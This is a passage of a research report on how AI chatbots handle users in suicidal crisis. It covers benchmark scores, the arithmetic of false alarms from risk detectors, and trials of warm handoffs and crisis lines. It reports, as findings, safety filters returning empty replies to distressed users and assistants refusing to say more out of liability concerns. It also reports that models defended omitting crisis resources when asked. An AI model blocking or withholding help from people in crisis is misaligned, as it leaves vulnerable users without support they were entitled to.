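| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (88.4), Muse Spark 1.3 (84.9), Muse Glimmer 30B (80.6), Llama 4 Maverick (41.2) |
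| Thinking Machines | Inkling (78.5) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 Max (77.6), Qwen3.7 Plus (72.9) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra (76.4), GPT-5.6 Sol (73.6), GPT-5.6 Luna (72.7), GPT-OSS 120B (63.7) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2P6 (75.2), Kimi K3 (73.4) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (71.6), Claude Opus 4.8 (71.4), Claude Fable 5 (69.4), Claude Sonnet 5 (68.0) |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 (71.2) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek v4 Flash (69.7), DeepSeek v4 Pro (69.2) |
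| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (68.9), Gemini 3.1 Pro (68.8), Gemini 3.5 Flash (66.9) |
| Mistral | Mistral Large (59.1), Mistral Large 3 (58.8) |

The similarities between the models are more informative than the differences in the table, many of which are too small to matter. The median model met 98% of the criteria on not lecturing the user and 95% of those on avoiding harmful content, but only 70% of those on directing the user to specific help and 46% of those on calming the situation. Replies were no better when the user was closer to acting.

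Rein and colleagues call the main weakness the recognition-action gap. For a model *m*, it is a conditional probability:

*G*(*m*) = P(the reply misses at least one resource criterion | it meets every recognition criterion)

A resource criterion specifies a step towards help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Of the 36,337 replies across all models that met every recognition criterion, 12,824 (35.3%) missed at least one resource criterion. That share was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the weakest.

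Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in the gap and found that 94.5% offered some route to a human. In 77%, the model named a crisis line or an emergency service. The usual fault was generic advice where the clinician had wanted something specific. In 8% no route was adequate to the risk, and in 5.5% there was no route at all. The gap covers 35.3% of users whose crisis the model fully recognised, so about 2% of those users were offered no route to a person.

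That calculation leaves out the roughly one-third of replies that missed a recognition criterion. In some of these replies, the model may have overlooked the crisis, while in others it may have responded to the crisis without naming it. Clinicians agreed less about recognition than about any other part of the scoring, because the instructions did not specify whether a reply had to state the danger or could act on it without doing so.

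A higher score also may not mean a better reply. The best evidence comes from clinicians who said whether they would send particular replies to the user. When a clinician would send one reply but not another, the reply they would send met more of the criteria about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Clinicians barely agreed with one another about which replies to send, so even this weak link is doubtful.

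Long replies also have an advantage, because they have more room to meet criteria. Muse Spark 1.2, the top model, wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and an adjustment for length drops it to seventh place. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space. But 747 words is a lot to read for someone who is drunk and crying, and the scoring does not penalise that. The gap barely changed with length, so short replies do not explain it.

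The omissions seem to come more from the models' standard for a good reply than from limits on what they can write. When Rein and colleagues showed models a criterion they had failed and two replies, the models nearly always identified the reply that met it. Without the criterion, they mostly chose their own reply, and their explanations often defended leaving out the resource. Leaving it out may sometimes be justified, but these results mean that a company could probably close much of the gap by deciding what its assistant should do and training it accordingly.

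A safety filter can also fail by blocking the reply. Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in 7.5% of attempts. This happened in 34% of attempts at conversations in which the user was becoming agitated, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and the consumer app may behave differently. Fable 5.1 returned nothing in only 1.7% of attempts. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given each empty reply the top score.

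### Other tests of suicidal crises

The closest alternative is VERA-MH, developed by the mental health company Spring Health. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to play a user with a set personality and level of risk, and another to judge the conversation through a series of yes-or-no questions. Unlike the fixed users in DistressBench, the simulated user can react to what the assistant writes.

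VERA-MH assesses every conversation under the same five headings: detecting risk, confirming it with a direct question, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and staying within the limits of an AI. It includes some users who are not at risk, so it can penalise false alarms. DistressBench cannot measure needless referrals, because all its users are in some kind of distress. VERA-MH also marks an assistant down for giving the user too many resources, so a reply's length could raise its score on DistressBench but lower it on VERA-MH.

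Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared VERA-MH's automated judge with six of Spring Health's clinicians on 90 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between the judge and their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were. Spring Health has an interest in the test's success. In *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026), it urges employers to require VERA-MH when choosing AI tools.

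Still, the two tests gave the same main result. When Bentley and colleagues applied VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models, the models scored highest on detecting risk and none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care, as Rein and colleagues report. The agreement is reassuring because the tests use different conversations, criteria and judges. But both measure models against what clinicians want to see, so neither can show whether the missing steps would have changed what a user did next.

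In an older test, from 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent 29 mental health chatbots a series of messages that expressed increasing suicidal risk. None of the chatbots met their full standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a relaxed standard, and the other fourteen met neither. The test's standards differ too much from those of DistressBench to measure progress by comparing the results.

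Simulated conversations may not resemble real ones. Stamatis and Hull (2026), whose company Slingshot AI makes a mental health assistant, point out that the usual safety tests are small and that nobody knows how closely their language matches what real users write. They therefore audited more than 20,000 real conversations with the assistant. Outside researchers rarely have access to such data, and the companies that hold it have a stake in the results.

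### False alarms when danger is rare

An assistant that treats every user as suicidal would score very well on a test made up only of crises, but it would be useless among ordinary users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that is right, for each of these users there are more than 600 others whom a detector could flag by mistake.

Two numbers describe such a detector. Its sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the share of users at risk, then

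share of flags that are correct = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

For the detector imagined earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and with *p* at 0.15%, this gives 0.00135 / (0.00135 + 0.009985), or about 12%. The table shows how the result changes with specificity. The last column assumes 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Specificity | Correct flags per million users | False flags per million users | Share of flags that are correct | False flags per week |
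|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 12 million |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% | 1.2 million |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% | 120,000 |

Finding more of the people at risk would barely improve the accuracy of a detector's flags. Even if a detector with 99% specificity caught everyone at risk, only 13% of the people it flagged would be at risk, because nearly all its errors come from the much larger number of people who are safe.

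A 12% hit rate is good enough for gently asking users how they are doing. For each person at risk who saw the question, seven who are safe would see it too. A novelist writing a death scene might find it odd, but could ignore it. The assistant does need to answer the user's request as well as ask the question. Users can feel abandoned when a chatbot withdraws, and *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that this may also discourage them from seeking help. At this hit rate, withdrawing would cut off seven people who are safe for each person at risk.

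Calling the police is different, because even at 99.9% specificity, 43 of every 100 calls would be about someone who had shown no signs of planning or intent, and the police would receive 1.2 million such calls a week. A correct flag also doesn't mean that someone is about to die. If one in twenty of the people correctly flagged were in immediate danger, and the detector couldn't tell which, only about 3% of the calls would concern someone in immediate danger. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but most of the visits would be unnecessary at any realistic figure.

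In practice the numbers could be worse, because a detector that checks every message has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags one message in a thousand, and each user sends 50 messages a week. If the errors are independent, nearly 5% of safe users will be wrongly flagged at least once that week. If the detector still finds 90% of the users at risk, fewer than 3% of the users it flags will be at risk. A company that advertises 99.9% specificity should therefore say whether that figure is per message, per conversation or per person.

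Asking a direct question can increase the share of flags that are correct. Among a million users, the first detector flags 11,335 people, of whom 1,350 are at risk. Suppose the assistant asks each of them whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and that 90% of those at risk say yes, along with 5% of the others, perhaps because they are joking or misread the question. That leaves 1,215 people at risk and about 500 who are not, so 71% of the remaining flags are correct. But 135 people at risk have said no, in addition to the 150 the detector missed, so an assistant should keep offering help to someone who says no.

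### Why a lower threshold does not cure both errors

ChatGPT Health's results show the limits of reducing missed emergencies by making assistants more cautious. If OpenAI had raised every answer by one level of urgency, all 33 missed emergencies would have been directed to the emergency department. But so would the 77% of "24 to 48 hours" patients whom ChatGPT Health had placed correctly, and nobody would have been told to stay at home.

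Needless referrals also do harm. They lengthen the queues for people who need help, and they can teach users to ignore the advice. If an assistant sends a user to hospital for a sore throat and then for a pulled muscle, the user may stay at home when it gives the same advice for a heart attack.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found this trade-off across their 15 models, in that those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The models ranked the cases in much the same order of urgency and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds separately for each model, accuracy improved without making the models worse at recognising emergencies. They tested this on new messages about the same vignettes, so it may not carry over to new cases. But it suggests that some of the over-triage comes from poor calibration, which a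 company could reduce by making its assistant less cautious about mild cases but not severe ones.

Changing the triage thresholds can't help when the model can't distinguish between two patients and only one is in danger. The assistant then needs more information, which can reduce both missed emergencies and over-triage. Jia and colleagues found that without measurements, OpenEvidence missed 25% of the emergencies and over-triaged 79% of the patients who could have stayed at home. With measurements, it missed none and over-triaged 58%. More information doesn't always reduce both errors, though. For ChatGPT Health, measurements cut over-triage from 95% to 34%, but the share of missed emergencies went from 47% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

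Most people at home don't have blood test results, but they can often answer questions. Someone with suicidal thoughts can say whether they have a plan, whether the means are within reach and whether anyone is with them. Someone with asthma can say whether their inhaler is still working. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of the free-text answers in their test asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply. They propose giving the model scripted answers to its questions before scoring its advice, and they call this the most important missing experiment in the field.

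## Giving a phone number compared with making the connection

An assistant that recognises an emergency can refer the user to a service or connect them directly through a warm handoff. There seems to be no published trial of warm handoffs from AI chatbots, so the best evidence comes from hospitals and clinics, and from apps and websites that encourage people to contact crisis lines.

### How a hospital connects a patient to a phone line

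Two hospitals in Kansas used a detailed procedure for connecting patients who smoke to a quitline, a phone service that helps people stop. Richter, Faseru and colleagues (2012) explain the reasons for it in *Using “warm handoffs” to link hospitalized smokers with tobacco treatment after discharge*. Bedside counselling needs to continue after the patient goes home, so many hospitals fax the patient's details to a quitline, which then rings the patient. In earlier studies of primary care, only 16% to 42% of people referred by fax enrolled. At one of the two Kansas hospitals, 5% of patients referred by fax said six months later that they had used the service.

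The warm handoff has six steps:

1. A hospital counsellor visits the patient, asks about withdrawal symptoms and checks whether the medication needs changing.
2. The counsellor explains how the call will work and leaves a brochure.
3. The counsellor rings the quitline from the patient's room.
4. The counsellor tells the quitline that an inpatient from Kansas is on the line, then transfers the call to the patient's mobile or bedside phone.
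5. The counsellor leaves the room and tells the nurse that the patient is on a call. A quitline coach enrols the patient, helps them plan how to stay off tobacco, and books the next call. This takes about 20 minutes.
6. The counsellor comes back, asks how the call went, and offers to arrange a prescription.

The last step matters because the coach is outside the hospital and cannot arrange the prescription. If nobody came back, the patient could go home without the medication the coach just recommended.

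Richter and colleagues also planned for interruptions, which are common on a ward. The counsellor waits if a doctor needs the patient for a few minutes and returns later if the doctor needs longer. If the interruption comes during the quitline call, the coach can finish the enrolment, which takes about five minutes, and book the counselling for another time.

### What each step would require of an assistant

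Before connecting the man writing at 3 a.m. to a crisis counsellor, the assistant needs his consent to speak to a counsellor now and his separate consent to let the counsellor see what he has written. He may want the first without the second. The assistant should also tell him who will answer, how long the wait is likely to be, and when a counsellor might send emergency services.

The assistant then needs a live channel, meaning one that signals when a person has answered. A link that opens the phone's dialler doesn't do this, because the assistant can't detect whether the man called, gave up in the queue or put the phone down. A counsellor who joined the existing chat would solve this, but the crisis line and the AI company would have to agree to the arrangement and build it together.

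Google and OpenAI have made it easier to reach a crisis line, but the user still has to start the contact and explain the situation again. *An update on our mental health work* (Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "one-touch" panel in Google's Gemini that appears when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The user can call, text or chat with a hotline or open its website, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. On its help page about crisis lines, OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to contact a counsellor by whichever method they prefer and to explain in their own words what they are going through.

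A summary could spare him some of that. The Kansas counsellors pass on almost nothing, and the quitline asks its own intake questions, so a warm handoff can work without a detailed summary. But repeating a wish to die is harder than repeating how many cigarettes you smoke. From a few lines, the counsellor could learn that the man has had suicidal thoughts all week, worked out a method tonight and is alone. The danger is an error in the summary. If it states that he has no means within reach when he never mentioned the subject, the counsellor might not ask. The man should be able to read and correct the summary before it is sent, and the counsellor should ask about immediate danger anyway.

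The assistant also needs a fallback, because the man is less likely than a patient on a ward to still be there in an hour. If nobody answers within a set time, the assistant could try a text line, help him write to someone he trusts, and keep talking to him in the meantime. If he is about to act, it should urge him to call emergency services without waiting for the crisis line. The quitline's five-minute enrolment is also a reason for the counsellor to take his number first, so that someone can ring back if the connection drops.

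Once the counsellor arrives, the assistant should stop giving advice, since two helpers might contradict each other. It would be useful for the assistant to check back afterwards, because the man may have promised the counsellor to move some pills out of reach or to ring his doctor in the morning, but it would need his permission to start that conversation.

### Nearly everyone enrolled, but no more of them quit

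A randomised trial by Richter and colleagues, published in 2016, compared the warm handoff with a fax. Everyone in it wanted to stay off tobacco after leaving hospital.

| Result | Warm handoff | Fax |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled with the quitline | 99.6% | 59.6% |
| Not smoking after six months, confirmed by a test | 25.4% | 25.3% |
| Used medication to stop smoking after discharge | 25% | 32% |
| Cost to the hospital per patient | $5.77 | $9.41 |

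This is the strongest evidence that a warm handoff connects more people. The handoff enrolled 40 more patients per 100, but the share who stopped smoking hardly differed, which is a reason not to treat connection as the goal.

The fax group also received good care. Both groups had 20 minutes of counselling that covered much the same material, the fax patients with a hospital counsellor and the warm handoff patients with a quitline coach. The handoff therefore partly replaced one counsellor with another, which explains why it cost the hospital less and may also explain why it achieved no more.

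The extra people who enrolled may also have benefited less than the others. They would not have enrolled after a fax, and some may have taken the phone mainly because someone handed it to them. Quitting smoking takes months, and the quitline offered three to eight calls, while enrolling took only one. Lower use of medication in the warm handoff group could also have offset some of the benefit, although the reason for that difference is unclear.

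The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If enrolling raised a person's chance of stopping smoking by five percentage points, 40 more enrollments per 100 people would produce only two more non-smokers per 100. That is well within the trial's margin of error, which runs from about five fewer to six more.

A first contact may help a suicidal person more than a smoker, because someone who might die tonight could benefit from a single conversation in a way that a smoker probably doesn't. But the deferral rule still applies, so a higher connection rate reduces harm only if the human does more good than the assistant would have done alone.

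The fax was also a stronger referral than a phone number on a screen, because the quitline called the patient. If the hospitals had only handed out the number, enrolment would probably have been lower than 59.6%. A crisis line could do the same without a live transfer by letting users request a callback through the assistant. A next-day call would be a poor choice for the man at 3 a.m., but it might suit someone who is distressed and in no immediate danger.

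### Why studies of clinics disagree

Many primary care clinics employ mental health clinicians and encourage doctors to introduce patients to them in person, which is called a warm handoff. Richter and colleagues cite two early reports of large gains from this practice. In one, 80% of patients attended their first appointment after a warm handoff, compared with 20% after a spoken or written recommendation. In the other, 80% to 90% enrolled in treatment, compared with 10% with less intensive methods.

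A much larger study, *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (Pace, Gergen-Barnett and colleagues, 2018), found no gain in attendance. It examined the records of 2,690 patients at Boston Medical Center, which serves mainly low-income and minority patients. Doctors had introduced 21% of them to a mental health clinician in person (a warm handoff), and front desk staff had booked appointments for the rest. Overall, 40% of the patients came to their first appointment. After adjustment for age, diagnosis and other differences, the odds of attending were practically the same with a warm handoff as without one (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.18).

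Waiting time mattered more. Patients were more likely to attend if the appointment was within 30 days of the referral, and even more likely if it was on the same day. Pace and colleagues suspected that clinicians had turned some warm handoffs into same-day appointments without recording the handoffs. They repeated the analysis as if every same-day appointment had begun with a warm handoff, and still found no link between handoffs and attendance.

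The studies may disagree partly because "warm handoff" meant different things. In the model Richter and colleagues describe, a specialist in the same building enrols patients and begins treatment before they leave. The handoff and the first treatment session are then almost the same event, so a high enrolment rate is unsurprising. In Boston the specialist was also close by, but most patients met them, went home and had to come back. Pace and colleagues add that in a busy clinic, the introduction may have left out things it should have included, such as brief counselling.

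If this explanation is right, the benefit comes mostly from starting help at once and less from the introduction itself. A crisis counsellor who joins the chat within a minute is then like the specialist down the corridor, while a transfer into a 40-minute queue is more like the Boston appointments, however warmly the assistant makes the introduction.

The other explanation is selection bias, because the doctors in Boston chose which patients got a warm handoff. Pace and colleagues suggest that doctors may have used warm handoffs for the patients they thought least likely to attend, such as those with severe illness or doubts about mental health care. Medical records capture only some of those reasons, so statistical adjustment can't remove the bias completely.

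When doctors choose which patients get a warm handoff, their choices can create an apparent benefit or hide a real one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keen patients attend 60% of the time and reluctant ones 20%, however the doctor refers them. A doctor makes 100 warm handoffs, 80 of them for keen patients, and gives slips of paper to 100 others, 80 of them reluctant. Attendance will be 52% after a warm handoff and 28% after a slip, although the handoff had no effect. Now suppose that 80 of the warm handoffs go to reluctant patients and 80 of the slips to keen ones, and that each handoff raises the chance of attending by 24 percentage points. Attendance will be 52% in both groups, so the handoff will appear to have no effect.

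An AI company could make the same mistake with its own data. Users who press a hotline button are probably more willing to talk to a counsellor than those who ignore it, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the button's effect. To measure that effect, the company would have to choose at random which users see the button.

### Answering people's reasons for not calling

A live transfer still depends on the user's agreement, and many people in crisis don't want to call anyone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested whether a short automated exchange could change their minds, using Koko, an app on which users help one another to see stressful situations differently. In 2017, Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions. The trial followed the 1,580 whose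 posts suggested a crisis, as judged by software and, in uncertain cases, by three human moderators.

All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control version of the app showed only this list. The other version also asked users how likely they were to try one of the services. Only 21.8% chose "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not making contact, and could tap one to read a brief reply. Users who feared a visit from the police, for instance, read that counsellors send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

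The most common reason, chosen by 53%, was that they just wanted to chat. Forty-three percent didn't want anyone to call the police, 31% felt their thoughts were too intense to share, and about 14% had no phone. A live text transfer could help people without a phone and might partly satisfy those who just want to chat, but it wouldn't address the fear of the police.

Several hours later, Koko asked users whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group that received the exchange said yes, against 39.8% of the control group. Jaroszewski and colleagues describe this as a 23% increase, which is relative. The absolute increase is nine percentage points, or one more person using a service for every 11 who received the exchange. But only 41% of the participants answered. If none of the others used a service, the shares fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more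 person using a service for every 23 who received the exchange.

The answers may also overstate how many people talked to a counsellor. Someone who only opened a web page could answer yes to "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" Even among users who had told the app they were not in crisis and it had misjudged their post, 41% of those who later answered said they had used a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these users had hidden a real crisis. That is plausible, but a loose reading of "try" would produce the same result. Morris is also a co-founder of Koko.

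The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, tried the same idea and recorded what people did next. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,222 people who had taken the helpline's online self-test, had severe suicidal thoughts and did not expect to contact the helpline. Everyone gave a reason for their reluctance, most commonly that their problems were not serious enough. Half then read general advice, and the other half read a message matched to their reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help.

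Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the matched message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice. The difference could easily be due to chance. The matched message did increase how likely people said they were to contact the helpline later, so it is risky to judge a handoff by what people say they intend to do.

The two trials' results could differ because only the treatment group on Koko had to say how likely they were to seek help, while both groups in the Dutch trial answered that question and gave a reason. If answering it prompts people to act, Koko would show a gain and the Dutch trial would not. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that asking may have had an effect of its own, and they found that neither which reasons users chose nor how many they explored predicted who went on to use a service. Alternatively,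 the matched messages may not work, and the Koko result may reflect who chose to reply.

The click rate in both Dutch groups is more encouraging than the comparison between them. Fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, 22% of all participants clicked through, even with dropouts counted as refusals, and all participants had started out reluctant. The trial ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". A plain choice at the right moment may be more effective than a persuasive message, though the study's volunteers may also have been more willing than most. Because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers couldn't tell how many people who clicked went on to speak to a counsellor.

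Repeated prompts did much worse in a small American study. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) adapted the Koko exchange for a phone app and followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. The app surveyed them six times a day. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, the app would, at most once a day, offer crisis services and reply to their objections.

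It did so 221 times, to 36 people. They opened and submitted the prompt 87% of the time, but in the follow-up surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. In 46% of those surveys, people said they hadn't thought it would help, and in 42% they said they had handled things on their own. With so few people and no control group, the study can't show that such prompts never work. Even if 8% of people responded to them, there would be about a one in twenty chance that nobody in a group of 36 did.

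Past experience probably mattered, since a third of the participants had called a crisis line before and rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. The Koko exchange corrects misconceptions, such as the belief that every call brings the police, but it does much less for someone who has called a crisis line and found it useless. When the app asked people which kind of service they preferred, they chose text 81 times and phone calls 19 times, so an assistant that offers only a phone number may lose people who would have agreed to a text conversation.

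*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of a related exercise on social media. Zuromski and colleagues regard this test and the Koko trial as promising, but point out that nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do the same. A chatbot could respond to the reason a person gives, whereas Koko offered a menu of five reasons. But it could also argue for too long with someone who has already said no.

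### How people in crisis react to hotline messages

Ajmani and colleagues collected accounts from 53 people who had turned to an AI in a crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, including those whose chatbot kept recommending one. One person became frustrated because the chatbot did little except tell them to call a helpline, and eventually went to sleep.

This is weak evidence that referrals do harm, since it rests on very few accounts. The number of people who didn't call is also less alarming than it sounds, because only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts when they turned to the AI. More often the trigger was a conflict or loss involving another person, such as a partner's infidelity or the death of a parent, and many of the 53 may have needed a friend or a therapist more than a crisis counsellor. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said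 they would often or always be likely to use one.

Most of them did act afterwards. According to Ajmani and colleagues, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One person used the chatbot to get through the night and called their regular therapist in the morning. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have done the same without the AI. But a company that counts only calls to a crisis line would record all of these people as failures.

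Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that a standard referral can backfire. In their example, a teenager who mentions their distress for the first time gets a prewritten helpline message, feels dismissed, and is less willing to tell anyone again. They argue that AI assistants habitually refuse to say more because companies want to avoid liability.

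Their alternative comes from programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to notice the signs of a crisis, calm the person and connect them to help. A chatbot that followed this model would ask directly about danger, keep talking before and during the referral, and look for help the person would accept, such as a local support group, an online counselling session or advice about housing. If the man at 3 a.m. doesn't know how to begin a crisis call, the chatbot could play the counsellor and let him practise his first sentence.

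The mental health experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed suggested similarly small steps, such as naming people who might be supportive or finding somewhere to go the next day. One had designed an online quiz for people unsure about getting tested for sexually transmitted infections. Each question also taught them something about testing, and the result directed them to a clinic. The expert thought that people in a crisis, too, often know they need help but aren't ready to seek it.

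Kaveladze and colleagues recognise that a chatbot can be so comforting that users come to rely on it. They want it to say that trained people are a more reliable choice, and to recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects. They also note that a companion app that has played a zany alien friend for months will seem jarring if it suddenly becomes an authority on suicide, but that the alien character is poorly suited to handling a crisis.

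Their paper is a commentary and reports no test of the approach. Several of its authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The proposal is sensible, but the trials on Koko and in the Netherlands give reason for caution about how many more people will make contact after a better conversation. The conversation also takes time, which someone who has already swallowed pills doesn't have.

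### Live transfer from a chatbot is still untested

In August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues proposed a research agenda on chatbots and suicide risk in young people, treating live transfer as an open clinical question. They would first measure how often young users contact the services that chatbots recommend. Outside researchers can't currently do this because the companies hold the data. They would then test whether chatbots can overcome young people's reluctance to contact these services, which may be partly a fear that someone will tell their parents. Finally, they would test whether live transfer increases the use of services and improves outcomes.

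They note that experts recommend continuity of care for people at raised risk of suicide, but say it is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. No trial of live transfer seems to have appeared since. Google's panel in Gemini is the closest widely used feature, and the company's announcement contains no figures on how many people use it or reach a counsellor.

A good trial would randomly offer some users a live transfer and others a phone number, and give both groups the same access to emergency services. It should compare everyone offered a transfer with everyone offered a number, because comparing only those who accepted would bring back the selection bias of the clinic studies. Researchers should use the crisis line's records to check who got through, rather than rely on users' reports as the Koko trial had to. They should also follow people long enough to learn whether they were better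 off, because the quitline trial shows that connecting many more people does not necessarily improve their health.

That last requirement is by far the hardest. With the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares with the outcome in the two groups. Suppose that 20% of people reach a counsellor when they get a number and 40% when they get a transfer. About 80 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Now suppose that 2% of people given a number attempt suicide in the next three months, and that a transfer cuts this to 1.8%. Detecting that would take about 73,000 people per group.

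No single hospital could run the larger trial, but the biggest AI companies could probably find enough people within weeks. Following up with them would be harder, because participants would have to agree to later contact or let researchers see their medical records. A more practical first trial could measure suicidal thoughts and distress over the following days. These vary more than attempts do, so the trial would need far fewer people.

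## What crisis lines achieve and how many more people they can take

A live transfer helps only if a counsellor is free and the conversation does some good. For users in the United States, that counsellor would usually work for the 988 Lifeline, so any plan to send more people there depends on its results and spare capacity.

### What happens after someone contacts 988

Suppose the man at 3 a.m. calls 988. He first chooses between a line for veterans, a line in Spanish and a centre in his own state, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that oversees the Lifeline. If he chooses the local option, his call goes to a centre near his approximate location. If nobody there picks up within two minutes, the call moves to a national backup centre, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a Government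 Accountability Office (GAO) audit. A backup counsellor can handle the crisis but knows less about the clinics and mobile crisis teams near the caller.

Texts still go to the state that matches the phone's area code, so a text from someone who moved from Ohio to Oregon and kept their number would go to Ohio. SAMHSA plans to start using location for texts by April 2027. People who use the website's chat instead enter their zip code and say whether they are having thoughts of suicide. Texts and chats move to a backup centre after five minutes. Some states don't staff them around the clock, so a text or chat sent at 3 a.m. might well go to a backup counsellor. The Spanish service has no backup, so its callers wait until one of its own counsellors is free.

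The counsellor should then ask whether he is thinking of suicide now, whether he has a plan and whether he has tried before, but counsellors don't always ask. When Ramchand and colleagues monitored 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines in 2014, counsellors at centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review by Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), reports these figures.

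Next, the counsellor and caller may work through a safety plan like the one a clinician would use, including emergency contacts and ways to keep lethal means out of reach. Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, interviewed 28 staff members, who mostly liked the method but described its limits on the phone. One said that 15 minutes, or even 50, was too short to do much for someone with years of trauma. Some callers became guarded when asked about lethal means or emergency steps, because they feared the police or a hospital. Most of the evidence for safety plans comes from clinicians who already know the patient.

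If he agrees, someone from the centre may ring him a day or more later to ask how he is. He has to give a phone number for that, which some callers to an anonymous service won't want to do.

Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline is open 18.5 hours a day, according to *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review by Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026). An assistant that serves people in Lebanon needs another plan for the remaining five and a half hours.

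### Whether callers feel better

Most studies of crisis lines compare callers' distress at the start and end of the conversation. Spahn and colleagues found that telephone lines in several countries, including Lebanon, consistently reduced distress. Text and chat services with trained counsellors had similar results. Among suicidal people who used the American Lifeline's chat, for example, two-thirds found it helpful and 45% said they felt less suicidal by the end.

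Some results are less encouraging. Mishara and colleagues had observers rate the urgency of callers' suicidal thoughts in 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec. Urgency fell in 16% of calls, rose in 8% and stayed the same in 76%.

Before-and-after comparisons are also weak evidence, because people tend to call when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later without the call. Hoffberg and colleagues judged about 80% of the 33 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias. Many studies left out the callers at greatest risk, the people an assistant most needs to hand over.

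A randomised trial by Gould and colleagues gives better evidence on a narrower question, whether training counsellors helps callers. The Lifeline's centres received a suicide intervention course in random order, so the researchers could compare trained counsellors with those still waiting for the course. Across 1,507 monitored calls, the odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 74% higher with a trained counsellor. The trial shows that callers' state at the end of a call depends partly on the counsellor's skill, but it can't show whether calling is better than not calling.

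Comparing callers with people who never called would not show what crisis lines achieve either. Chan and colleagues found that older people in Hong Kong who used a telephone helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of the city's older population, probably because people at higher risk are more likely to use a helpline.

### What happens in the following weeks

Crisis lines also refer callers to care, but most callers don't follow through. Gould and colleagues interviewed 654 Lifeline callers about two weeks after a counsellor had referred them, and only 42% had done so. Of the callers already in treatment, 77% had used a mental health referral, compared with 26% of the rest. For someone with no therapist, a handoff from an assistant to a crisis line may therefore lead only to another referral.

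The Veterans Crisis Line refers callers to the government's health system for veterans. Britton and colleagues linked its call records to medical files and found that most referred callers came in for care within seven days. However, 91% of the callers in the study had used that system in the previous five years, and some would have come anyway.

Follow-up calls seem promising. Spahn and colleagues report that in another study by Gould and colleagues, about 80% of 550 callers who received follow-up calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. The figure rests on the callers' own judgment, and there was no comparison group. People who accept follow-up calls and then agree to an interview are probably also among the most grateful. The figure is still a good reason to run a trial, because an assistant could help to arrange follow-up calls.

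### Whether 988 has reduced suicides

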